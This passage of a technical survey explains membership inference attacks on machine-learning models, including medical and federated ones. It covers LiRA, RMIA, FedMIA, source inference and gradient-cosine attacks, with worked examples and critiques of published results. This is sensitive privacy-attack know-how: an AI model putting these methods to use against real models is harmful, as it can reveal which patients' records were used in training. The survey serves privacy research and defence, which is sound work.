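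In a hypothetical example with two patients, all the standard deviations are 1. Anna has a rare combination of symptoms, and her average logit is 4 in shadow models trained on her record and 1 in the others. The target model gives her true diagnosis a probability of 97%, which is a logit of 3.48. The density at that logit is 0.348 under the Gaussian for models trained on her record and 0.0186 under the Gaussian for the others, so $\Lambda$ is about 19. Beth is a textbook case, and her average logit is 4.9 in models trained on her record and 4.5 in the others. The target model gives her true diagnosis a probability of 99%, which is a logit of 4.60, so $\Lambda$ is 0.96. The loss attack would rank Beth as the likelier member because her loss is lower. Under LiRA, her result is uninformative, while Anna's is fairly strong evidence of membership.

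The ratio multiplies the attacker's starting odds. If half of the candidates are members, the chance that Anna is one rises to 95%. If only 1% are members, it rises to 16%.

Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version for an attacker who cannot train new models for every candidate. It uses only shadow models that did not train on the record and estimates how often such a model would be at least as confident as the target. For Anna the estimate is 0.7%, so an attacker who allows an FPR of 0.1% would not classify her as a member. The target's confidence would have to be about 98.4% for the attacker to do so. Both versions require a lot of computation to train the shadow models. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another takes about 26 hours.

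### What newer tests of LiRA find

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with 256 shadow models. They first trained CIFAR-10 classifiers much as Carlini and colleagues had, then added stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images. Finally, they combined these measures with a different network, pretrained on a large general image collection.

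| Training | Accuracy on new images | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original | 93.6% | 10.3% | 95% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 67% |
| The same measures with a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.5% | 49% |

The attack was weaker on the more accurate classifiers. The first classifier's loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, although its accuracy differed by only about six percentage points. In the other two rows, the loss was less than twice as high on new images. A developer who checks only the accuracy gap can therefore miss most of what the attack exploits. Offline LiRA also did worse than its inventors, Carlini and colleagues, had reported. On the first classifier, it found 3.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, about a third of what the online version found, whereas they had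 reported at most a fifth fewer.

The last column of the table comes from a stricter test, with a target FPR of 0.001%. Most evaluations choose the threshold from the target's scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker does not have. With about 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% is a quarter of a record, so this method allows no false positives and the precision is 100% by construction. Jebreel and colleagues instead took the threshold from the other shadow models. The actual FPR and the precision then varied between targets. The standard deviation of the precision was 35 percentage points in the second row and 45 in the third, so an attacker could not know how far to trust the predictions of membership for any one model.

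Across 12 repetitions of the experiment with different random seeds, the attack flagged 4,833 images, but only 367 of them every time. LiRA's ranking of the images was more stable. Any two repetitions shared an average of 330 of their 500 highest-ranked images. One run can therefore indicate roughly which records are at risk, but an auditor who protects only the records it flags will miss many others.

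### RMIA, which needs fewer models

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the number of models an attacker has to train. Their robust membership inference attack (RMIA) compares the candidate $x$ with many other records $z$ from the same population:

$$\text{score}(x) = \Pr_{z}\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)\,/\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(z)\,/\,p_{\text{ref}}(z)} \geq \gamma\right]$$

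Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the average confidence of the reference models, which serve as shadow models, and $\gamma$ is at least 1. Suppose the target is 97% confident about Anna and the reference models average 73%, so her ratio is 1.33. A comparison patient with confidences of 90% and 88% has a ratio of 1.02, so with $\gamma = 1$ Anna beats him. If she beats 480 of 500 comparison patients, her score is 0.96, and the attacker labels her a member if this is above the chosen threshold. In the offline version, no reference model was trained on the candidate, and the attack raises $p_{\text{ref}}$ slightly to compensate.

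One or two reference models are enough because the comparison records partly replace LiRA's fitted distributions. If the target is more confident than the reference model on every record, the ratios for $x$ and $z$ rise together and the score hardly changes. The attacker doesn't need to know which comparison records are members.

RMIA loses its advantage over LiRA with more than about 128 shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues cite a comparison in which LiRA, at an FPR of 0.1%, identified a substantially larger number of vulnerable records than RMIA. The two attacks perform similarly on tabular data. Pêra and colleagues tested both on nine datasets, including hospital and student records, with six types of centrally trained model. Averaged over the models, online LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.59 across the datasets, and online RMIA's ranged from 0.47 to 0.60.

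Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, used RMIA to attack two published models that read chest X-rays. One was trained on the CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR, which come from different American hospitals. The attacker trained no models and used a third public model as the only reference. On 25,000 images from each collection, the attack had an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model. Because the members and non-members came from different hospitals, the attack may have partly detected the hospital rather than membership. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a real attacker would face the same difference.

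### Which patients a diagnostic model exposes

Knolle and colleagues then measured the risk to individual patients. For each of seven medical datasets they trained 200 models centrally, each on a random half of the patients. From these models they estimated the two Gaussians for every record, which give its own AUC directly:

$$\text{AUC}(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

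$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With the numbers above, Anna's record has an AUC of 0.98 and Beth's 0.61. A patient's score is the highest AUC among her records, since recognising any one of them reveals that she is in the data. Chance can raise this maximum for a patient with many records, but it cannot explain scores near 1, because with 100 models on each side the standard error of a record's AUC is about 0.04 when the attack has no information.

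The attack was hardly better than guessing for most patients and in aggregate, but every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients. The size of this group depended strongly on the model. Among skin images, none had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network (about 1.5 million weights), but one in ten did with the largest. The largest network had also learned from 14 million everyday photographs and used sharper images than the smallest, so size alone doesn't explain the increase. The result is in some tension with that of Jebreel and colleagues, whose pretrained network leaked less, though they also changed the measures against overfitting and reported an average over all records.

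Patients from small groups were often among the most vulnerable. In a mammography dataset, images with a suspicious finding were nearly 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset, although the models predicted only breast density. In an emergency department dataset, records of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% as overall.

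An attacker may not need the full record either. Knolle and colleagues blanked out everything in the emergency records except age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack weakened overall but still worked well on some patients.

### What federated training changes

Knolle and colleagues state that federated learning provides no protection against these attacks, because the attacks target the finished model and don't depend on where the data were during training. None of their models was trained with federated learning. An attacker can send the same queries to a federated model, but three things about the attack change.

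Averaging dilutes each client's influence on the global model. In a federation of ten equally large hospitals, when one patient's record changes her hospital's weights, the change is one-tenth as large in the global model after that round. The hospital's own model contains the full change before averaging. Dilution doesn't remove the record's effect on the global model, since the hospital trains on the record again in every round it joins.

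The attacker may also lack suitable data. An outsider would have to simulate the whole federation to imitate the target, including how patients differ between hospitals. A member hospital has real patients to train on, but perhaps not the same mix as its partners. This mismatch can greatly increase false positives. In the offline attack on Anna, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% was a logit of 4.09, based on an average of 1 in models that had not trained on her record. If the other hospitals treat more patients like her, the true average might be 2. The same threshold would then wrongly flag her record in 1.8% of models that never trained on it, 18 times as often as intended.

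Pêra and colleagues tested how an attack's success changes when the attacker imitates the target with a different type of model, and found that it often improved. Their dataset of 417 liver patients left only about 50 non-members for the test, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

Membership inference on the global model can show that a record was used in training, but not which client supplied it. In a federation of two hospitals, each can still identify the source, because any member that is not its own patient must come from the other. With ten hospitals, an attacking hospital needs a further attack to identify which of the other nine supplied the record. A server that queries each client's model separately avoids this problem, because membership in a client's model points to that client.

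There is still little evidence from federated models. Pêra and colleagues divided tabular data equally among three clients and let an outsider query the finished model. Most attacks did about as well as guessing. For XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, federated training reduced the attack's success, but the model also predicted poorly.

Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, used LiRA on classifiers of aerial photographs. They divided the 2,100 images of the UCM dataset among 10 clients and the 10,000 images of AID among 20. They ran each training method 32 times on random halves of the training images and attacked each run with the other 31 as shadow models, so the attacker could imitate the federation almost perfectly. In FedFT, one of the methods they tested, clients share only the average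 features of each class instead of weights.

| Training | UCM: model accuracy | UCM: LiRA AUC | AID: model accuracy | AID: LiRA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 97.1% | 0.785 | 93.4% | 0.689 |
| FedAvg | 87.3% | 0.695 | 84.4% | 0.600 |
| FedFT | 90.3% | 0.653 | 74.6% | 0.580 |
| Each client alone | 79.1% | 0.565 | 71.2% | 0.542 |

FedAvg leaked less than centralised training on both datasets, as one would expect from dilution. But its models were also about ten percentage points less accurate, so they may simply have learned less from each record. On UCM, FedFT was both more accurate than FedAvg and harder to attack, an exception to Duong and colleagues' conclusion that privacy falls as accuracy rises. On AID, FedFT lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy for a small gain in privacy.

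The last row is the most doubtful, because Duong and colleagues do not say whether they count other clients' images as members when they attack a client that trained alone. If they do count them, nine out of ten "members" in the UCM test were never in the attacked model's training data. An attack that recognised all of the client's own images and none of the others would then have an AUC of only about 0.55, close to the 0.565 they report. Their TPRs at 0.1% FPR, between 5% and 9% for LiRA, are also imprecise, because the UCM test has about 735 non-members and an FPR of 0.1% therefore allows less than one false positive.

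*Res-MIA* avoids the need for shadow models and extra data altogether. The attacker repeatedly halves an image's resolution and enlarges it to its original size, until after five steps the $32 \times 32$ image has become a single patch of colour. The proposed explanation is that a model relies on fine detail to recognise its training images and loses confidence faster when that detail disappears. The score is the average loss of confidence per step in the class that the model first predicted:

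$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x_{k-1}) - f(x_k)\big) = \frac{f(x_0) - f(x_K)}{K}$$

Here $f(x_k)$ is the confidence after $k$ of the $K = 5$ steps. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier that ten clients had trained with FedAvg, each holding 5,000 images from an even split. On 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the loss attack. With the threshold set to find 80% of members, it wrongly flagged 19% of non-members, half as many as the loss attack did.

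The second form of the equation casts doubt on the explanation because the intermediate steps cancel out. The score depends only on the model's confidence in the original image and in the final patch of colour, not on how quickly the confidence fell in between, so two queries would give the same score as the six the attack makes. The attack's success also depended heavily on how the image was enlarged. Smooth interpolation instead of solid blocks reduced the AUC to 0.72, below that of the loss attack. The test included neither LiRA nor RMIA. It also divided the data evenly among clients, so it provides little evidence about hospitals with different patients.

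### Whether any of a person's data was used

In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) studied person-level (or subject-level) inference attacks in cross-silo federations where one person's records may be spread over several organisations. According to *Res-MIA*, they found that combining signals over the training rounds made these attacks effective even with some defences in place.

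An attacker can combine weak evidence from several records into strong evidence that a patient's data was used in training. Suppose a patient has ten scans, either all in the training data or all absent, and LiRA gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the ten results were independent, the combined ratio would be $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The true ratio is lower because scans of the same patient resemble each other, so the results are not independent. In a federation, one hospital may also have contributed her scans while another has not, which weakens the combined signal further.

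The attacker may not need a record from the training set. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records also shifted the model's predictions on her later, unseen records. This happened even when her health had changed, which suggests that some models recognise features of the patient as well as of the disease. The study was about misdiagnosis and did not test an attack, but the same shift could reveal a patient's participation to someone who has only a more recent scan.

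A record-level test makes an attack look weaker than it is if some of a patient's scans are in the training set and others serve as non-members, because the model will be unusually confident about the supposed non-members too. Knolle and colleagues' first experiments assigned individual records at random and so underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records. They therefore put either all or none of a patient's records into each training set. A federated test would have to do this across hospitals, which requires knowing which records in different hospitals belong to the same person.

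## Membership inference from client updates

An honest-but-curious server that sees each client's update in every round has more information than an attacker who sees only the model's predictions. It can link what it learns to a particular client, track a record's loss during training, and compare one client's update with the others from the same round.

### Words that occur in a batch

Most text models begin with an embedding layer, a table with one row of weights per word. Only the rows for words that occur in a batch have a non-zero gradient. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, used these gradients for one of the first membership attacks on joint training. The attacker notes which words have a non-zero gradient in each round. If all the words of a candidate text occur in the same round, the attacker labels the text a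 member.

The attacker was one of two clients and found the other's gradient by subtracting its own from the change in the global model. A server would receive that gradient directly. The clients exchanged gradients after every batch, 3,000 times in all. One model predicted the ratings of healthcare reviews on Yelp from the 5,000 most frequent words. The other predicted the gender of FourSquare users from the places they had visited, treating each of 30,000 locations as a word.

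The attack found every member, because a batch contains all the words of every member in it. Its precision fell as the batch size grew. For the reviews, it fell from 0.92 with 32 texts per batch to 0.62 with 512, and for the locations, from 0.99 with 100 users per batch to 0.62 with 2,000. A larger batch contains more words, so it is more likely to include all the words of a text that is not in it. If half the candidates were members, a precision of 0.62 would mean that the attacker wrongly labelled about 61% of non-members as members.

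In FedAvg, an update covers a client's whole dataset, so the list of words it reveals would be too long to identify most texts. Nasr and colleagues similarly object that the attack works only with word embeddings and very small batches. They wanted an attack that would work on ordinary networks and on updates sent after a full pass over the data.

### A classifier trained on gradients

The passive server stores a client's model from several rounds. It runs the candidate record through each stored model and computes each layer's output, the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights. A neural network takes these values and the record's true class and returns a probability of membership. It processes the rounds jointly, so it can learn how the values change during training.

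In the experiments, four clients each sent an update after every pass over their data, and the server analysed five of these updates per client. The server knew half of the target client's training records and trained its attack network on them. Nasr and colleagues then tested the network on equal numbers of other members and non-members. The table compares the server's accuracy with that of a passive fellow client and that of an attack on the weights of a single finished, centrally trained model.

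| Data and model | Server | Fellow client | Weights of a centrally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| Texas hospital discharges | 66.4% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records | 72.4% | 65.8% | 73.4% |

The server did better than an attacker with one finished model on the photographs. It did slightly worse on the hospital and shopping records, even though it had five models. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which dilutes each client's influence on the model that starts each round. In a separate test with AlexNet, the accuracy of a fellow client's attack fell from 89.0% with two clients to 67.2% with five. With four clients it was 76.7%, compared with 73.1% in the main results for apparently the same setting, so differences of a few percentage points may not mean much.

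Nasr and colleagues also tested an attacker who has a mixture of members and non-members but does not know which is which. The attack compresses the signals for each record into one number, sorts the records into two clusters, and labels the cluster with the smaller gradients as members. They tested it only on finished models, and it was right in 75.0% of cases for AlexNet and 66.3% for the hospital records. Both figures are within about two percentage points of the accuracy of the attack that knew half of the members.

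It is less clear how much the gradients add to what the model's predictions already reveal. Zheng and Li, in *CMI*, cite a proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues that an optimal attack gains nothing from the gradients. The proof depends on assumptions about how training distributes the weights, and it applies to a finished model, not an update. The main evidence that gradients help comes from Nasr and colleagues' results on DenseNet. Their introduction reports an accuracy of 54.5% from predictions alone, but their table of results gives 67.7%, so the gain from the weights may have been about 7 percentage points instead of 20.

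### Why an update resembles its members' gradients

Nasr and colleagues compute a candidate's gradients on the client's model. A server can also compare the candidate's gradient directly with the update the client sent. Suppose a hospital has $n$ records with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and its update is their average $g$. The server computes the candidate's gradient $h$ at the same weights and measures the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

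$$\cos(g, h) = \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert}$$

If the candidate is record $j$ in the hospital's data, then $h = g_j$, and the numerator contains a term that a non-member lacks:

$$g \cdot h = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert h \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot h\Big)$$

The first term is always positive. The sum measures how far the candidate's gradient overlaps with those of the hospital's other patients, and a non-member has such an overlap too. If the gradients of different records are all at right angles to each other, the overlap vanishes. A non-member then has a cosine of 0, and a member has

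$$\cos(g, h) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}}$$

which equals $1/\sqrt{n}$ if all the gradients have the same length. For a hospital with 3,000 records, this is about 0.018. Such a small value is detectable only if the cosines of non-members are even closer to zero. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a cosine with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.0008 for a network with 1.7 million weights. In this ideal case, the member's cosine would be more than 20 standard deviations above zero.

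Real gradients are less random. In *Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models*, Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023) observed that they come close to this behaviour in image classifiers with far more weights than the task requires, once the weights are near values that generalise well. The survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) reproduces their example of AlexNet on CIFAR-100 after 250 passes over the data. Li, Li and Ribeiro's attacks became more successful when they added surplus weights without changing the type of network, as expected from the argument. The attacks need no private data apart from the candidate record.

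Near-orthogonality is much less plausible early in training, when most records push the weights in similar directions. The assumption also fails in small models. In the logistic regression on Danish and Norwegian patients, the gradient of a record is $(p - y)\,x$, so two survivors of similar age with the same medication have nearly parallel gradients. A patient from elsewhere who resembles the hospital's own patients would also have a high cosine.

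The formula is proportional to $\lVert h \rVert$, so the cosine works better for members that the model has not yet learned well. A record that the model has already learned well has a small gradient and contributes little to the update, so the cosine misses it. A loss attack is more likely to recognise such a record.

With many local steps, the comparison is only approximate because the server computes $h$ at the weights it sent out. The comparison should become less exact as the local model moves further from those weights.

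### Following a record over many rounds

The accuracy of the attack by Nasr and colleagues depended strongly on which training rounds the server observed. In *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021) compared that attack with their own at the same points in training. Their attack uses only the probability that the client's model gives to the correct class in each observed round. It also requires some known members.

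| Passes over the data after which the server looks | Nasr and colleagues | Zari, Xu and Neglia |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 | 85.1% | not reported |

According to Nasr and colleagues, the increase occurs because a network first learns general features, which reveal little about any one record, and fits the unusual records later. The simpler attack, which uses a short series of probabilities, was more accurate in all three comparisons than the large network that also takes in every gradient.

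Later attacks summarise such a series in different ways. The loss-series attack averages a record's loss over the rounds, and the average-cosine attack does the same with the gradient cosine. FTA, which Chang, Edwards and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures the slope of the loss or of the confidence. A slope helps because records differ in difficulty. Suppose an unusual member's loss falls from 6.0 to 4.8, 3.7 and 2.7 over four observations, while a typical non-member's falls from 3.0 to 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1. The non-member has the lower average loss, 2.45 compared with 4.3, so the loss-series attack ranks it as more likely to be a member. But the member's loss falls by about 1.1 per observation and the non-member's by 0.3, so FTA ranks them correctly. FTA would do worse on an easy member, whose loss starts low and has little room to fall.

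SeqMIA, originally an attack on centrally trained models, uses a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, that learns how to summarize the values from each round. The network receives five values per round: the loss, the highest output probability, the spread of the probabilities, and two forms of entropy. *United We Defend* compares these attacks in a test without defenses, where ten clients trained a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-100. Training ran for 100 rounds, and the attackers used one snapshot from every ten rounds. The test had 5,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and 9,000 of the non-members came from the other clients.

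| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss series | 0.65 | 10.5% |
| Average cosine | 0.78 | 6.4% |
| FTA, slope of the confidence | 0.71 | 2.2% |
| FTA, slope of the loss | 0.80 | 2.2% |
| SeqMIA | 0.89 | 10.6% |

The two metrics rank the attacks differently. The loss series has the lowest AUC, but at a low false-positive rate it finds as many members as SeqMIA and almost five times as many as FTA. SeqMIA's TPR varied by about 4.5 percentage points between random seeds, so the tests cannot show which of the two finds more members at that false-positive rate. Unlike the simple averages and slopes, SeqMIA needs labelled examples to train its network.

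These attacks work best if the target takes part in many rounds, as a hospital would. In a federation that picks a random tenth of its clients each round, a client joins about 10 out of 100 rounds. Zheng and Li calculate that the chance of the same client joining all 100 is $10^{-100}$, and they criticise earlier work for assuming that the target does so. An honest-but-curious server must follow the protocol, so it can't choose the target more often.

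### Finding the client that holds a record

Hu and colleagues developed a source inference attack, in which an honest-but-curious server tries to identify which client supplied a training record. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an extension of membership inference. In a simple version, the server runs the record through each client's returned model and picks the client whose model has the lowest loss. If ten hospitals were equally likely to be the source, random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

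The attack compares the hospitals' models after local training, before the server averages them. All hospitals begin a round with the same weights, so any differences between the returned models come from their local data. The model from the hospital that trained on Anna's record should have a lower loss on that record than the other models. The server can repeat this comparison each round and combine the results.

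A hospital's model may also have a low loss on Anna's record because its other patients resemble her. If only one hospital treats her rare disease, the server could easily identify it as hers even if its model hasn't memorised her record. But if her hospital sees few such patients and another specialises in them, the server may pick the specialist hospital instead. When clients have very different data, a high success rate could therefore mainly reflect the attacker's ability to recognise a hospital's type of patient.

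### FedMIA compares the target with the other clients

FedMIA uses the same comparison between clients to decide membership. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the other clients' updates can replace LiRA's shadow models, so the server needs no extra data. If no two clients hold the same record, none of the other clients trained on it when the target client has it, and at most one did when the target doesn't.

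In each round $t$, the attack has three steps:

1. The server reduces every client's update to a single number that measures how well it fits the candidate record. FedMIA-II uses the cosine between the update and the candidate's gradient at the global model. FedMIA-I uses the loss instead, with the direction of the test reversed because members have lower losses.
2. It takes the numbers of all clients except the target and discards any that lie more than three standard deviations above their mean, since those clients have probably trained on the record. It fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to the rest.
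3. It calculates how much of this Gaussian lies below the target's number $M_t$.

The final score is the average over all $T$ rounds, and the server labels the record a member of the target's data if the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$\Lambda_t = \Phi\left(\frac{M_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right), \qquad \bar{\Lambda} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Lambda_t$$

$\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues call this a one-tailed likelihood-ratio test, but like the offline version of LiRA, it does not estimate how a model behaves after training on the record.

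In a hypothetical federation of ten hospitals, the server tests whether Hospital A trained on Anna's record. In one round, the cosines of the nine other hospitals, in thousandths, are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 2.58. Hospital A's cosine is 6, which is 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, so $\Lambda_t$ is 0.97. If two further rounds give 0.81 and 0.92, the average is 0.90, and a server using a threshold of 0.85 would classify Anna's record as part of Hospital A's training data. For a hospital that did not train on her record, and whose patients are no more like Anna than the other hospitals' patients are, the average should be near 0.5.

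The filter in step 2 has no effect in this example. None of nine numbers can be more than $\sqrt{8}$ (about 2.83) standard deviations above their mean, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. With a limit of three standard deviations, the filter can remove something only if there are at least 11 other clients. The main experiments by Zhu and colleagues used ten clients in total, so the filter never removed anything in them.

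This does little harm as long as the clients' data are disjoint. Suppose the last hospital, not Hospital A, trained on Anna's record, and the last hospital's cosine is 20 instead of 5. The mean rises to 2.7 and the standard deviation to 6.5. If Hospital A has a cosine of 1, its score falls from 0.50 to 0.40, which is a change in the correct direction because Anna's record is not in its data.

Real hospitals may share patients. If Hospital A and one other hospital both trained on Anna's record and both have a cosine of 6, Hospital A's score falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. If the four hospitals with the highest cosines all had her record and a cosine of 6, the score would be 0.86. An attack on records that many clients hold would therefore miss more members. Duplicates are more of a problem for source inference, which assumes that only one client holds each record.

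Zhu and colleagues support the averaging with a theorem that any record whose average score reaches $\delta$ must also have reached $\delta$ in at least one round. This is true of any average and doesn't limit the number of false positives. A non-member whose scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would exceed 0.9 in about 30 of 300 rounds. The evidence that averaging separates members from non-members therefore has to come from experiments.

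### What the FedMIA experiments found

In the main tests, ten clients trained for 300 rounds on evenly divided data, and the server had access to every update. Each client had 5,000 images in the CIFAR-100 tests and 1,500 in the tests on DermNet, a collection of skin disease images. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with the AUC in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | DermNet, AlexNet | DermNet, ResNet18 |
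|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 0.18% (0.58) | 0.36% (0.67) | 0.27% (0.68) | 0.27% (0.51) |
| Single cosine | 7.26% (0.78) | 5.48% (0.80) | 9.53% (0.74) | 0.73% (0.59) |
| Loss series | 25.3% (0.82) | 16.82% (0.73) | 22.8% (0.94) | 32.2% (0.52) |
| Average cosine | 54.66% (0.85) | 44.02% (0.85) | 41% (0.85) | 19.93% (0.63) |
| FedMIA-I (loss) | 53.78% (0.90) | 57.36% (0.84) | 48.23% (0.91) | 35.6% (0.64) |
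| FedMIA-II (cosine) | 66.98% (0.89) | 68.74% (0.89) | 62.27% (0.87) | 31.8% (0.62) |

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, FedMIA-II found 68.74% of members, while the single loss threshold found 0.36%. If 1% of the candidates were members, about 87% of the candidates FedMIA-II identified as members would actually be members. The loss threshold is a weak baseline, though, because it uses neither the training history nor the other clients' updates. Intermediate attacks show the effect of adding each. With the cosine, averaging over the rounds raised the true positive rate from 5% to 44%, and comparison with other clients raised it further to 69%. With the loss, the same steps raised it from 0.4% to 17% and then to 57%. Using many rounds therefore accounts for most of the gain with the cosine, while the other clients' updates account for most of it with the loss.

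Comparing clients was particularly useful in this test because the non-members included other clients' training data. Zhu and colleagues took a tenth of the test set and a tenth of every other client's data, which for CIFAR-100 comes to 1,000 photographs from outside the federation and 4,500 from inside it. The shared model has also learned from those 4,500, so an attacker cannot tell from a low loss alone whether a photograph belongs to the target or to another client.

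The results on DermNet with ResNet18 are harder to interpret. The loss series found 32.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, more than FedMIA-II did, but its AUC was only 0.52. Ranking the remaining members at random would have given an AUC of about 0.66, so the attack did worse than guessing on them, placing most below the typical non-member. This is possible if the client's data contain two very different kinds of record. The test is also small, with roughly 1,800 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows at most one false positive.

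Zhu and colleagues also varied the conditions on CIFAR-100. FedMIA-II became more successful until about round 200 and then lost around five percentage points, possibly because well-learned members have small gradients and contribute less to the updates. It also improved with more clients, which provide more updates for comparison. More local passes over the data helped too, apparently because the extra memorisation mattered more than the less exact cosine. When clients held different mixes of classes, the scores rose to as much as 99%, partly because the label alone can then reveal the client. However, *United We Defend* measured a TPR of only 12.4% for FedMIA-II on the same dataset and type of network, with fewer rounds and snapshots.

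The attack was much weaker on diffusion models, which generate images. Zhu and colleagues had the clients share embeddings, which guide a diffusion model, instead of classifier weights. FedMIA-II found 4.5% of members on Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, with an AUC of 0.59, and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, with an AUC of 0.62. The loss threshold found 1.1% and 0.8%, respectively. The Tiny ImageNet model trained for only 20 rounds, compared with 300 for the classifiers, and each client had 1,000 images. The shorter training and smaller updates may explain the lower scores as much as the type of model does.

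## Secure aggregation and attacks that alter training

FedMIA and source inference work because the server sees each client's update. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server learns only their sum. The protocol stops some passive attacks completely, but it doesn't affect attacks on the global model, and a server that tampers with training can bypass it.

### How the masks cancel

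Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 12, 7 and 30, and the server needs only their sum, 49. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, both modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. The masks are 58 for A and B, 91 for A and C, and 23 for B and C.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
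|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 58 + 91 | 61 |
| B | 7 | − 58 + 23 | 72 |
| C | 30 | − 91 − 23 | 16 |
| Sum | 49 | 0 | 149, which is 49 modulo 100 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. A's message of 61 reveals nothing about its update, because any other update could also have produced 61 with different, equally likely masks.

Clients round each entry of a real update to a whole number, then add a separate mask to each entry. If hospital C lost its connection after A and B had sent their messages, the masks they share with C would remain in the sum. Clients therefore divide the secrets used to generate their masks among themselves in advance, so that if enough clients remain, they can work together to remove the leftover masks. The server gets a result only if a minimum number of clients finish the round.

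Secure aggregation guarantees only that the server learns nothing about the clients' inputs except what it can infer from their sum (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021, *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*).

### Which passive attacks remain

| Passive attack | Effect of secure aggregation |
|---|---|
| Server's attack on one client's models (Nasr and colleagues), FedMIA, source inference | Stops them, because they need each client's update |
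| Cosine between a candidate's gradient and an update | Still possible on the sum, with a weaker signal |
| List of words with non-zero gradients | Still possible on the sum, but the list covers all clients and so fits more non-members |
| Loss series, LiRA or RMIA on the global model | None |
| Fellow client's attack | None, because a client never sees the others' individual updates |

The first row has some experimental support. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a membership attack on the local models that clients send to the server during training on CIFAR-10. The attack's precision was as high as 70.4% on unmasked models and about 50% on masked ones. But a masked model is random by design, so this result mainly confirms that the masks work. The test did not include an attack on the sum of the models.

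In the ideal case where all gradients are at right angles to each other, a member's cosine falls from about 0.018 for one hospital with 3,000 records to $1/\sqrt{30{,}000}$, or about 0.006, for the summed gradients of ten such hospitals. That is still more than seven standard deviations above zero for a network with 1.7 million weights, but the server can no longer tell which hospital holds the record.

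A server that sees only the sum of clients' updates has roughly the same view as a client. In CIFAR-100 tests by Nasr and colleagues, a client's passive attack was less accurate than that of a server that saw individual updates, but still far better than guessing.

The server may also be able to recover individual updates by comparing rounds. If hospital A misses a round and the model has barely changed, the difference between the sums with and without A is close to A's update. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack that extends this idea to many rounds. The server must know who took part in each round and send the same weights every time, and each client's training data must stay the same. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that recovering only the features the attack needs gives more accurate membership inference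 than recovering the whole update. Neither approach works if all hospitals join every round, because the sums then always cover the same clients.

Models other than neural networks have the same problem. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), institutions use secure aggregation to combine patterns of immune-cell activity. The study tests whether the combined patterns reveal who donated cells. The attacker reconstructs a person's data from the patterns and measures the error, which tends to be smaller for donors whose data helped to form the patterns.

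### Membership inference on a sum

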